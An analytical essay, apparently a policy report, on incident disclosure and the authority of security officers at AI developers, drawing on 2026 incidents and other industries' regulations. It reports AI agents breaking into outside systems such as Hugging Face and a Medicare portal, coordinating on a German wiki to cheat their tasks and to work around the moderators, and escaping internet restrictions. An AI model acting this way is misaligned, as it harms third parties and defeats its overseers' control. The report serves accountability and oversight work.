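OpenAI has since changed its practice and says it will notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information. It told the government of New South Wales about a later break-in within 48 hours. Kwon attributed this speed to monitoring that raises an alarm during training if a model misuses the internet. So OpenAI reported faster both because it found the incident sooner and because it was more willing to report it.

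By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Its review went back to November 2025 and covered about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The number of organisations suggests that notifying outsiders had become part of somebody's regular work and that engineers could no longer treat it as an occasional favour to each other, though it's little guide to how serious each case was.

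### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also used DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German programming wiki, for roughly two months to exchange tips on cheating in their tasks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others.

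*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity ended abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses had looked at the site. The Nightingale Collective, the group that investigated the wiki, gave this account and inferred that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI confirmed the episode only on September 5, after Reuters had reported it, and did not say when it had learned of the activity.

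Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not cover executives.

OpenAI's stated reason was that the episode resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. It was "past time for us to define standards", the company wrote in a post that Gizmodo quotes. This argument has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the European Union's code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki case fits neither category cleanly. The site let anyone edit it, so the agents did not need to break in.

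A company doesn't need a standard to write to a wiki's moderators. The moderators were deleting pages that the company's agents kept adding, and an email could have told them what was happening and when it would stop. The lack of a standard is a better reason to hesitate over a public announcement than to leave the moderators uninformed.

OpenAI told one authority about the wiki, the European Commission, which confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report but did not say when. In the United States, Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask about similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. Without the date of the European report, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was informing the Commission while it declined to inform Congress. A security officer who keeps a single record of who was told what,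 and when, could answer that question.

### An older choice to keep quiet

The New York Times reported in July 2024 on an earlier security breach at OpenAI. A hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from an employee discussion forum, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had stolen nothing about customers or partners, and believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

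In 2023 OpenAI was the victim, so it was reasonable to decide whom to tell by asking whether customers or partners had lost anything. That test doesn't work when the company's own agents do the damage. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face break-in had no impact on OpenAI's customer data, but that is irrelevant to Hugging Face. The test would also have missed Medicare and the wiki's moderators, because neither would have counted as a customer whose data OpenAI had lost.

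| OpenAI incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | Who heard, and when | Stated reason for silence or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Staff and board in April 2023; the public in July 2024, from the press | No customer or partner data taken; no known foreign government involved |
| German wiki | About two months in 2026, including June | Weeks before September, according to employees | The public on September 4, from outside researchers, with OpenAI's confirmation on September 5; the European Commission on an undisclosed date | No industry standard; similar to cases already disclosed |
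| Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | August | A public email address on September 10 | Wanted more facts first |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 20 | Hugging Face on July 20; the public on July 21 | Had not traced the break-in to its own agents |

The public first learned of both the forum breach and the wiki case from journalists or outside researchers. In each case, OpenAI decided that the incident was not a kind it needed to announce, and the people who made that decision had an interest in the outcome.

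### When several developers share a tester

Developers sometimes hire contractors to run cyber evaluations, and those contractors may also need to hear about an incident. Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google occurred in tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. Google at first chose not to publish its cases, which dated from May.

The contractor builds the test environment, so it is the natural one to check that the network is closed and that every target belongs to the test. But the developer supplies the model, knows best what it can do and remains accountable for what the model does to people outside the test. Each can easily assume that the other has checked. Before the model starts, the developer's security officer could require a simple trial in which a harmless program tries to reach the internet and someone records that it failed.

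Warning the contractor's other clients is harder. A developer that discovers that a test environment leaks may not know who else is using it, and a confidentiality clause may stop it from asking. The contractor knows all its clients but has a commercial reason to treat the leak as one client's problem. Publishing an account of the incident can therefore reach clients whom the contractor has not warned, as well as inform the victim. Google initially published nothing, so other clients could not learn of the incident this way.

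A contract could settle much of this in advance by requiring the contractor to alert every client within a fixed time after finding a fault in a shared environment, and by allowing it to share the technical facts without naming the client affected first. The contract should also name the person at each developer who receives the alert, because a message to the research team that ordered the test may never reach the security officer.

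Anthropic's experience shows that a first search for victims can miss some. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the company had disclosed break-ins, going back to April, at three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, which its first review had missed. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry in October that the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" without finding a breach of an Australian government site. That is partly reassuring, but an officer who reports such a result should also explain how the search worked and what it could have missed.

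### Keeping the evidence and letting others see it

OpenAI's agents had put stolen material in a publicly accessible account, so OpenAI had good reason to remove it quickly. It arranged to preserve the files as well as remove them, and the files it kept included the Hugging Face credentials. If OpenAI had simply deleted the files, it might not have found the link with Hugging Face on July 20. Somebody has to insist on preserving files before deleting them, because engineers cleaning up an intrusion will usually want the intruder's files gone.

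Victims also hold part of the evidence. The researchers who investigated the German wiki rebuilt its deleted pages from the site's edit history, and Vanderbilt's traffic showed up on a public statistics page. Smaller sites may discard such records within weeks. A victim that is notified late can therefore lose the chance to find out what happened, so the first message should include a request to keep logs.

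Preserved evidence is of limited use to outsiders who can see only part of it. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to analyze the incident independently. But Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company asked them to look only at the events of July 7 to 13. This excluded what staff observed in May and June and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own cluster on July 19. Nolan adds that the three researchers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices.

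Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the arrangement to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. That seems too harsh, since the researchers produced a 91-page report and OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal made the stronger objection that evaluators depend on the developer for access and want to stay on good terms with it. A security officer who chooses both the evaluators and the period they examine has a similar conflict of interest, because the officer's own department may have made its mistakes in the weeks left out.

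### The channels that already exist

OpenAI already had a working channel for reporting flaws in other people's software. On July 6, a day after finding the intruder in its package service, it reported the flaw to the software's maker. Its policy for such reports provides for a disclosure team and a mailing list with restricted access. In some circumstances OpenAI may also pass information to computer emergency response teams, which relay security warnings, or to CISA, the United States cybersecurity agency.

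The policy covers product flaws, whereas Services Australia needed to know that somebody had been inside its portal, but much of the same process would still have been useful. A developer that cannot find the right person at a foreign agency can ask that country's emergency response team to pass on a message, which would probably have worked better than writing to a general inbox.

AI developers can also warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. In March 2025 it announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying model capabilities. This channel suits a warning about a shared contractor, but is much less suited to reaching a health agency or the moderators of a wiki, who would have no reason to join an association of AI developers.

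Many of these channels rely on a team or a shared mailbox, not a named person. Hugging Face's disclosure, for example, gave a general security address. A shared address still works when somebody is on holiday or leaves the company. But a mailbox that ten people read can reproduce the conditions of Darley and Latané's experiment, with each reader assuming that another will reply. A company can avoid this by publishing a shared address and making one named person on each shift accountable for answering it.

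### Writing before the facts are in

Kwon's reason for waiting is worth considering, because a developer that writes too soon may blame the wrong system, alarm an agency needlessly, or have to correct itself in public. With more than 100 organisations to notify, it could also waste a lot of other people's time by sending careless early messages.

Hugging Face's announcement of July 16 suggests that these drawbacks are often tolerable. The company had not identified the attacker or finished checking for affected data. It guessed wrongly that the agents ran on either a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model. None of this caused obvious harm. Users learned that they should replace their access tokens, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day.

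Incomplete statements do more damage when they reassure readers. On July 28, with its review far from finished, OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face break-in, though it mentioned a few accounts that models had entered during other evaluations. The statement may still be accurate, since the Medicare case was much smaller, but it would have given a reader in Canberra no reason to check a government portal.

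The victim of an ordinary attack may stay silent for a while so that the hacker does not notice the investigation and hide. A developer whose own agents are the intruder lacks this reason for secrecy because it can switch them off. It may still need to withhold technical details until the maker of a flawed product has fixed it, but that is a reason to write to the victim privately and publish later. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI on July 25 to release the details so that others could study them. OpenAI published its technical report a month later.

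Kwon did not mention legal risk, but it is probably a stronger motive for delay than uncertainty, because a notice gives a potential claimant evidence. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it learned that the intruder belonged to OpenAI. Delangue said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether his company would withdraw its complaint. The Australian government was considering whether the Medicare breach had broken Australian law.

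Delaying notice also has legal risks, and in some circumstances concealing a breach is a crime. The victim may have to report to its own customers or regulator, and it cannot do so while the developer withholds the facts. An early notice can limit the developer's exposure by giving only the dates, the systems and accounts involved, what the agents are known to have read or changed, and a telephone number, leaving causes and fault for later. Lawyers can approve the wording before any incident occurs.

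Somebody must have the authority to send the notice. OpenAI has promised to clarify who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves open who decides when a notice is appropriate. If the security officer needs the consent of the legal department or the chief executive for every first message, the officer can be held accountable for the wording of a notice but not for a delay in sending it.

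## Commercial pressure and the power to stop work

The chief executive who must approve a notice to a victim usually also sets the company's release dates. A notice may bring embarrassment or a lawsuit later, but an order to stop a training run costs the company money from the first hour. If the order prevents an incident, the officer who gave it has to justify the delay without an incident to point to.

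### How pressure reaches a security officer

Release dates put the most direct pressure on security staff. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees warned OpenAI executives about poor monitoring, and the executives cited the release schedule, according to a New York Times investigation reposted by the Pan-African News Wire. The Times also reported that staff had raised similar concerns for months and had asked about weaknesses in software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. Two employees said OpenAI dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said the company had slowed some development.

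Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned after three and a half years. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI works by trial and error, improving its guardrails when it finds problems, and that this "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. If Robinson is right, a security officer at OpenAI is mostly expected to fix problems after a release, and an officer who wants to hold back a release is working against the company's normal method.

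Budgets also constrain security officers, though less visibly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. That capacity could otherwise go to research or customers, so an officer without a budget has to ask for it from the people whose work it would slow down.

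Staff can also be short of time. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst, told the Times that his team's report of a serious ChatGPT flaw stalled in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted friends at the company and Dane Stuckey, the CISO. They were responsive, but few outsiders have such contacts.

Many employees also hold shares. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were tentatively planning to sell shares to the public as soon as the end of 2026, at valuations that could reach trillions of dollars. Some staff say this doesn't affect them. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving AI. He may well mean it, but a company can't design a security officer's post assuming that everyone who fills it will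 feel the same way.

### Whom the officer reports to

Anthropic's CISO appears to report to the chief technology officer, who also oversees product. A technology chief understands the systems and can move engineers onto a repair the same day, but he is also responsible for product delays. When security and the schedule conflict, he can decide alone which comes first, and the chief executive and the board may never hear about it.

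An officer who reports to the chief executive is, at least on paper, independent of the managers who set the product schedule, and can more easily get several departments to cooperate. However, the chief executive is also under commercial pressure, having promised investors growth and perhaps personally announced the launch date. The officer also needs to use the reporting line in practice. OpenAI employees told the Times that Sam Altman was not closely involved in security, so an officer who formally reported to him might still take most decisions to somebody else.

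Directors are less directly involved in launches and can protect an officer's job. But they know little beyond what management tells them, often own shares in the company, and aren't available at all hours to decide whether to end an evaluation.

A mixed reporting arrangement seems best. The officer would work day to day with an executive who can supply engineers and information, but could go to the board without that executive's permission. The board would set the officer's pay and approve any dismissal. The officer could stop work without anyone else's approval and would explain the decision to the directors afterwards, because waiting for the next board meeting would be too late for a run that is already going wrong.

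### An illustrative model of when to stop

A simple model shows why the officer's pay and reporting line matter. All the figures are hypothetical.

Suppose stopping a training run costs the firm *C*, and continuing it carries a probability *p* of an incident that costs the firm *L*. The expected cost of continuing is *pL*, so the firm gains by stopping when *p* exceeds *C*/*L*. If *C* is $2 million and *L* is $200 million, the firm should stop whenever the chance of an incident is above 1%.

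The officer bears only part of these costs. Let *a* be the officer's share of the delay cost, through a lost bonus or an angry superior, and *b* the officer's share of the incident cost. An officer who considers only these personal costs stops work when *bpL* is greater than *aC*, or when *p* exceeds *aC*/(*bL*). If *a* is 10% and *b* is 2%, this threshold is 5%.

When the chance of an incident is between 1% and 5%, the officer lets runs continue that the firm should stop. At 3%, for example, continuing costs the firm $6 million on average, while stopping costs it $2 million. The officer bears 2% of the first cost, or $120,000, but 10% of the second, or $200,000. The firm has therefore given the officer a personal reason to keep quiet. Ten separate runs with a 4% risk each would all fall below the officer's 5% threshold, but together they would have about a one in three chance of producing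 at least one incident.

| Who decides | Share of delay cost | Share of incident cost | Stops when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Officer under schedule pressure | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| Officer shielded from the schedule | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Officer who fears blame | 2% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Society, if outsiders also lose $200 million | All of it | All of it, $400 million in total | 0.5% |

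Cutting *a* to 2% lowers the officer's threshold to 1%, the same as the firm's. A board could do this by removing any bonus tied to launch dates and by ensuring that whoever is responsible for the schedule no longer decides the officer's pay.

Owning shares creates the gap only when the officer can sell them. Someone who keeps a thousandth of a company bears a thousandth of the loss from a delay and a thousandth of the loss from an incident, so *a* and *b* are equal. But an officer who expects to sell shares soon after a public offering bears the full effect of a delay to the offering, and may have little left to lose by the time an incident comes to light. Requiring the officer to hold the shares for several years would help.

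Even an officer whose incentives perfectly matched the developer's would take too many risks with other people's systems. When an agent breaks into another organisation, the victim bears part of the damage, and the developer may never pay for it. If outsiders would lose another $200 million, stopping work is worthwhile for society once the chance of an incident reaches 0.5%. For the officer to stop at that threshold, their share of the delay cost would have to fall to 1%, or the firm would have to be made to pay for the harm to outsiders.

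The model also assumes that stopping prevents the incident. If stopping only halves the chance, every threshold in the table doubles. OpenAI's repair in early July did even less, since its agents were back on the internet within two days. Nobody knows *p* accurately enough to tell 1% from 5%, so an officer who would rather not stop can usually find a defensible estimate that supports continuing.

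### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

An officer who delays work also risks losing the job. The best-known case at an AI developer involves an employee who had no security post. Morris (2024) reports in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* that the 2023 breach of OpenAI's messaging systems led Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, to send the board a memo saying the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024.

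Aschenbrenner gave his version in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He said OpenAI's human resources department formally warned him for sharing the memo with directors. When the company fired him a year later, he said, it told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. The company's stated reason was a leak. He said this referred to a safety planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive, and that colleagues often did the same.

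OpenAI told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's dismissal had nothing to do with the memo. Morris also cites a report in The Information that the company dismissed Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information to journalists, which differs from the accusation Aschenbrenner describes.

Outsiders can't determine why OpenAI dismissed him, and the company could have had a sound reason and still have resented the memo. But colleagues who heard only that he had gone to the board and later lost his job might reasonably have concluded that going to the board was risky. A written right to approach directors would have prevented OpenAI from treating the memo itself as misconduct. Whistleblower law protects some disclosures, but employees should not need a lawyer to find out whether they may send the board a memo about security.

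A similar dispute followed in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over what Bot Mutiny describes as the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies that they had acted within the working norms of the time and were not the source of a leak to the press. They also said the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is their own account, and they have an obvious interest in the dispute. But a security officer depends on those colleagues for warnings, so such fear would be a problem even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

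### The commitments Anthropic loosened

A written commitment can help an officer resist pressure, because the officer can cite a rule instead of having to win the same argument each time. It helps less if the company changes the rule as a deadline approaches.

In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model. The revised standard no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", a category that included employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Protecting weights from people who need them for their work is very hard, so the old promise may have been unrealistic. Still, a company that discovers this just before a release has a strong reason to weaken the promise rather than delay the release. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research publicly criticised the late change.

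In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the change to Time, saying that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models.

In terms of the model, Kaplan's argument is that stopping barely reduces *p*, because a competitor will soon build something just as dangerous. This is a serious argument about a catastrophe that any of several developers could cause, but it doesn't apply when a developer's own agents break into someone else's network. If Anthropic halts a leaking evaluation, it prevents further harm from that evaluation regardless of what OpenAI does.

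Awkwardly, the officer in charge of the policy was the one who explained why its firmest rule had to be dropped. He may have found the argument persuasive, but outsiders cannot tell what an officer without his research job and founder's stake would have advised.

### Who stopped work in 2026

Both companies nevertheless stopped a good deal of work in 2026, some of it expensive. The table gives the timing of each decision because halting work before outsiders are watching is better evidence of internal authority than halting it under public pressure.

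| Work stopped or slowed | When in 2026 | Who decided, as far as the company has said | Before or after public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three days of training on Mythos Preview, undone | February | "We" | Before |
| Anthropic: changes to training environments | April, for about a month | "We" | Before |
| Anthropic: most new product features, with about 150 engineers reassigned | From early April | The security team directed the wider effort | Before |
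| OpenAI: access to a long-running internal model | By July 20 | "We" | Before, as far as is known |
| OpenAI: ExploitGym runs | From July 19 | Incident responders | After Hugging Face's announcement, two days before OpenAI disclosed its role |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations and higher-risk training | After its July review | "We" | After OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI: training of models meant for release, for two weeks | Announced August 18 | "We" | After |
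| OpenAI: Astra work below new security standards | Announced August 7 | "We" | After Hugging Face, but prompted by internal tests |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | By September 25 | "We" | After |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced September 28 | Not stated; the head of safety gave the reasons | Before release, after months of exposure |

Anthropic's April effort is the strongest example of security staff overruling a schedule. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the security team led a company-wide programme that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Product teams paused most new features, and roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had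 to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

The programme missed third-party evaluations, where the break-ins happened. The earliest break-in occurred in April, while the programme was under way, and went undetected for about three months. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the United States Congress, points out that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The programme protected assets whose loss would hurt Anthropic, such as model weights and customer data, but overlooked a risk that fell mainly on outsiders. This is what the model would predict, though a single case could easily be an oversight unrelated to who bore the risk.

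OpenAI also reported suspending access to an internal model before it had to. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that limited use had revealed failures the company's tests had missed. OpenAI published this account on July 20, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

The August pauses were larger. On August 7, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI then announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks) for two weeks on models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company said its new security work had caused "great cost and delays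 to frontier research".

These decisions came while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Anthropic's insistence, days earlier, that it did not need to slow down because its own measures were good enough. Anthropic's August 31 post describes several weeks of paused training over the previous month, and training was probably paused when Anthropic made that statement.

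Halting work after an incident becomes public may be in a company's own interest. Once the public, Congress and future investors are watching, the company would lose far more from a second incident, so *L* rises and its own threshold for stopping falls. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing an OpenAI pause in his newsletter, thezvi, suggested that a company must first stop when doing so costs little, or when continuing would be costly, before anyone can expect it to stop at real expense. He also thought that weak alignment and oversight were by then hurting OpenAI's business. If so, the pauses reflect well on the company's judgement, but outsiders can learn little from them about what its security staff could do against its wishes.

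September's events fit this too. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the wider pause came hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing its agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites. OpenAI itself attributed the pause to a September 20 training run in which an agent got around its internet restrictions.

The monitor on that run raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion over whether it should have stopped. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule was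 a month old by then. The alert was genuine and the staff presumably had the power to act on it, so one person with a clear duty to decide might have stopped the run two hours sooner.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, since the model was due in October and no outsider had seen it misbehave. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quoted Saachi Jain, the head of safety, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Jain openly acknowledged a trade-off. Neither account makes clear whether she made the decision, recommended it or explained someone else's decision. This matters because a safety head who can block a flagship release has more power than any published OpenAI document gives the post.

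### NASA after Columbia

NASA has spent decades trying to keep engineering judgement separate from schedule pressure. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked three times for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return sixteen days after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

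The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported later that year that the schedule had influenced managers. NASA was trying to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and had given managers a screen saver that counted down to that date. Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. The board also found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe.

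AI developers face the same choice about the burden of proof. OpenAI's 30-minute rule reverses the burden that let the June 27 evaluation continue. So does a newer requirement, described in OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, that a model pass an alignment evaluation before staff may use it internally. Under a requirement like this, nobody has to be brave enough to order a halt, because the work doesn't start until somebody approves it.

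The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the safety requirements, decide on every exception to them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost, which in the model sets *a* close to zero.

NASA struggled to keep such an authority independent. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. The Columbia investigators later found that NASA had created the office without giving it that authority. After Columbia, NASA set up the technical authority under its chief engineer, then within a few years spread it through the engineering departments of its centres. The engineers there were closer to the projects and better informed, but they also worked more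 closely with the people whose schedules they might have to disrupt.

The final decision also stayed with the head of the agency. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come off the tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. He argued that waiting would only build up schedule pressure later, and that the astronauts could take refuge on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. The safe landing doesn't prove that he was right, but everyone knew who had objected and who had decided, and an AI developer could easily make that equally clear.

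### An officer who stops too much

A veto can also make an officer too cautious. Officers get no praise for a launch that goes well, but a serious incident might end their career or even lead to prosecution. One such officer in the table of thresholds bears 2% of the delay cost and 20% of the incident cost, and therefore stops work when the risk of an incident reaches 0.1%. At a risk of 0.2%, a halt costs $2 million to avoid an expected loss of $400,000, or $800,000 if harm to outsiders is included. If such halts happened every week, researchers would start hiding things from the officer, and the company would lose warnings as well as money.

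This is a good reason to limit the veto, but not to abolish it. The officer could order a short halt alone, but would need the chief executive's agreement for a longer one. A one-day halt that costs $100,000 is worth ordering at a risk of just 0.05%, if a day is long enough to find out whether the alarm is real and to prevent the harm. After that day, the chief executive could restart the work over the officer's objection, as Griffin did, but would have to send the board a signed statement of the reasons.

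The published record for 2026 contains more cases of work stopping too late than of work stopping needlessly. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. But the record is skewed because break-ins make the news more often than unnecessary halts do. A board that wants to know whether its officer stops work too rarely or too often needs a count of both unnecessary halts and warnings after which work continued.

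## What other industries' named officers show

American AI laws let a developer decide whether to name a security officer, but regulators tell banks, lenders and defence contractors whom they must appoint, what that person must sign or report, and in some cases what the company stands to lose. These rules are a good test of what a formal appointment can achieve, although they were written for companies protecting their own data rather than companies whose software gains unauthorised access to someone else's data.

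### New York's two signatures

The New York State Department of Financial Services licenses and supervises banks, insurers and other financial companies. It issued a cybersecurity rule in 2017 and tightened it with the *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023). All but the smallest companies must appoint a chief information security officer (CISO), who reports to the board in writing at least once a year on the main risks, any serious incidents and plans to fix material weaknesses. The CISO must also report significant events promptly. The board must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, with advisers if necessary, and confirm that management has provided enough resources.

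By April 15 each year, the company must either certify to the department that it materially complied with the rule in the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not. An acknowledgment lists the sections the company failed to meet and either gives a timetable for repairs or confirms that they are finished. The highest-ranking executive and the CISO both sign the filing, and the company keeps the supporting records for five years.

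Before the 2023 amendment, companies could file only a certificate of compliance, so a CISO with doubts had to choose between supporting a doubtful statement and causing a crisis. Now the CISO can honestly sign an acknowledgment of noncompliance instead. Because the chief executive must also sign, it is harder for them to claim later that security was someone else's responsibility.

The company must notify the department within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred. The department can treat a single failure to meet an obligation as a violation. When setting a penalty, it considers, among other things, whether the company gave misleading information and how far the board took part.

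New York's rule also requires a company's incident response plan to define "clear roles, responsibilities and levels of decision-making authority", and the company must test the plan every year with the staff and managers who are critical to it. Unlike an annual filing, these requirements might have helped OpenAI's on-call staff on June 27, when they advised that the ExploitGym evaluation could continue. A realistic exercise could have shown in advance that nobody was sure who had the final say on stopping an evaluation.

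The rule fits the Hugging Face break-in less well. A company has to report an incident only if it occurs at the company, an affiliate or a supplier. If a bank's own AI agent entered an unrelated organization's network without harming the bank's systems, the bank might not have to report it.

### The Safeguards Rule's "Qualified Individual"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies its Safeguards Rule to financial companies that banking regulators don't cover, such as mortgage brokers. The revised rule requires regular reports to companies' boards, a change the FTC made to improve accountability, according to the Federal Register's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021).

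The current text, in eCFR's *§ 314.4 Elements*, requires each company to designate a "Qualified Individual" to run and enforce its security programme. This person may work for an outside supplier, but the company remains legally responsible and must assign a senior employee to oversee them. New York has a similar provision.

The Qualified Individual reports to the board in writing at least once a year on the programme's condition, test results, security events and management's response to them. Nobody signs an annual filing for the FTC. The company must notify the FTC within 30 days of discovering a breach involving the information of at least 500 consumers, but an officer whose warnings the board ignores has no routine way to tell the FTC about them. The FTC can bring a case against a company that breaks the rule.

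Under the Safeguards Rule, a company is treated as knowing of a breach from the first day that any employee, officer or other agent knows of it, apart from the person who committed it. New York's AI law leaves open whose knowledge counts. If it used the Safeguards wording, a developer could not argue that its deadline began only when a note in a chat channel reached the head of security, so it would have a strong reason to pass such notes on quickly.

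### Three officials at a defence contractor

Companies that hold United States classified information must name three officials, whose duties appear in eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*. The facility security officer directs the measures that protect the information. The insider threat program senior official runs the programme for detecting threats from the company's own staff. The senior management official ranks above them and is usually the chief executive or majority owner, according to Blank Rome's *NISPOM Creates New Requirements for Senior Management Officials*.

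The senior management official appoints the security officer and the insider threat official in writing, and may give both jobs to one person. If two people hold them, the insider threat official must make the security officer an integral member of the insider threat programme. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no comparable link between its Responsible Scaling Officer and its CISO.

The senior management official must stay "fully informed" about the facility's classified operations and may not delegate accountability to a subordinate. This is the most demanding duty that any of the four regimes places on an organization's leader. OpenAI employees said Sam Altman was distant from security. A chief executive that distant from classified work could be breaking the rule before any incident occurred.

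Each year the contractor inspects its own security and writes a formal report. The senior management official then certifies to the responsible government agency that the inspection took place, that other key managers heard the results, that the company corrected the problems and that management fully supports the programme.

The agency can check the official's account through recurring reviews, some of them unannounced. The contractor must arrange for inspectors to interview employees in private, and a company that refuses to take part cannot keep its eligibility for classified work. The trade guide *FSO Requirements for a Cleared Contractor* explains that a company's clearance also depends on all three officials holding personal clearances, whatever the company's size. Appointing an official in name only therefore puts the company's business at risk as well as security.

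### Britain's statements of responsibilities

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", which is the same problem Thompson calls the problem of many hands.

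The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes a regime that began with banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Senior managers need approval from the PRA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), or both before they take up their posts. The regulators also receive a statement of responsibilities that sets out what each senior manager answers for. The firm draws up a map showing how its management and governance fit together. Each year, it must also certify that a larger group of staff below the senior managers are fit for their roles.

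The holder of the "Chief Operations Function" is responsible for internal operations and technology, so a bank's CISO may report to the accountable senior manager without being one. A few firms told the authority that the post was hard to fill because it covered so much.

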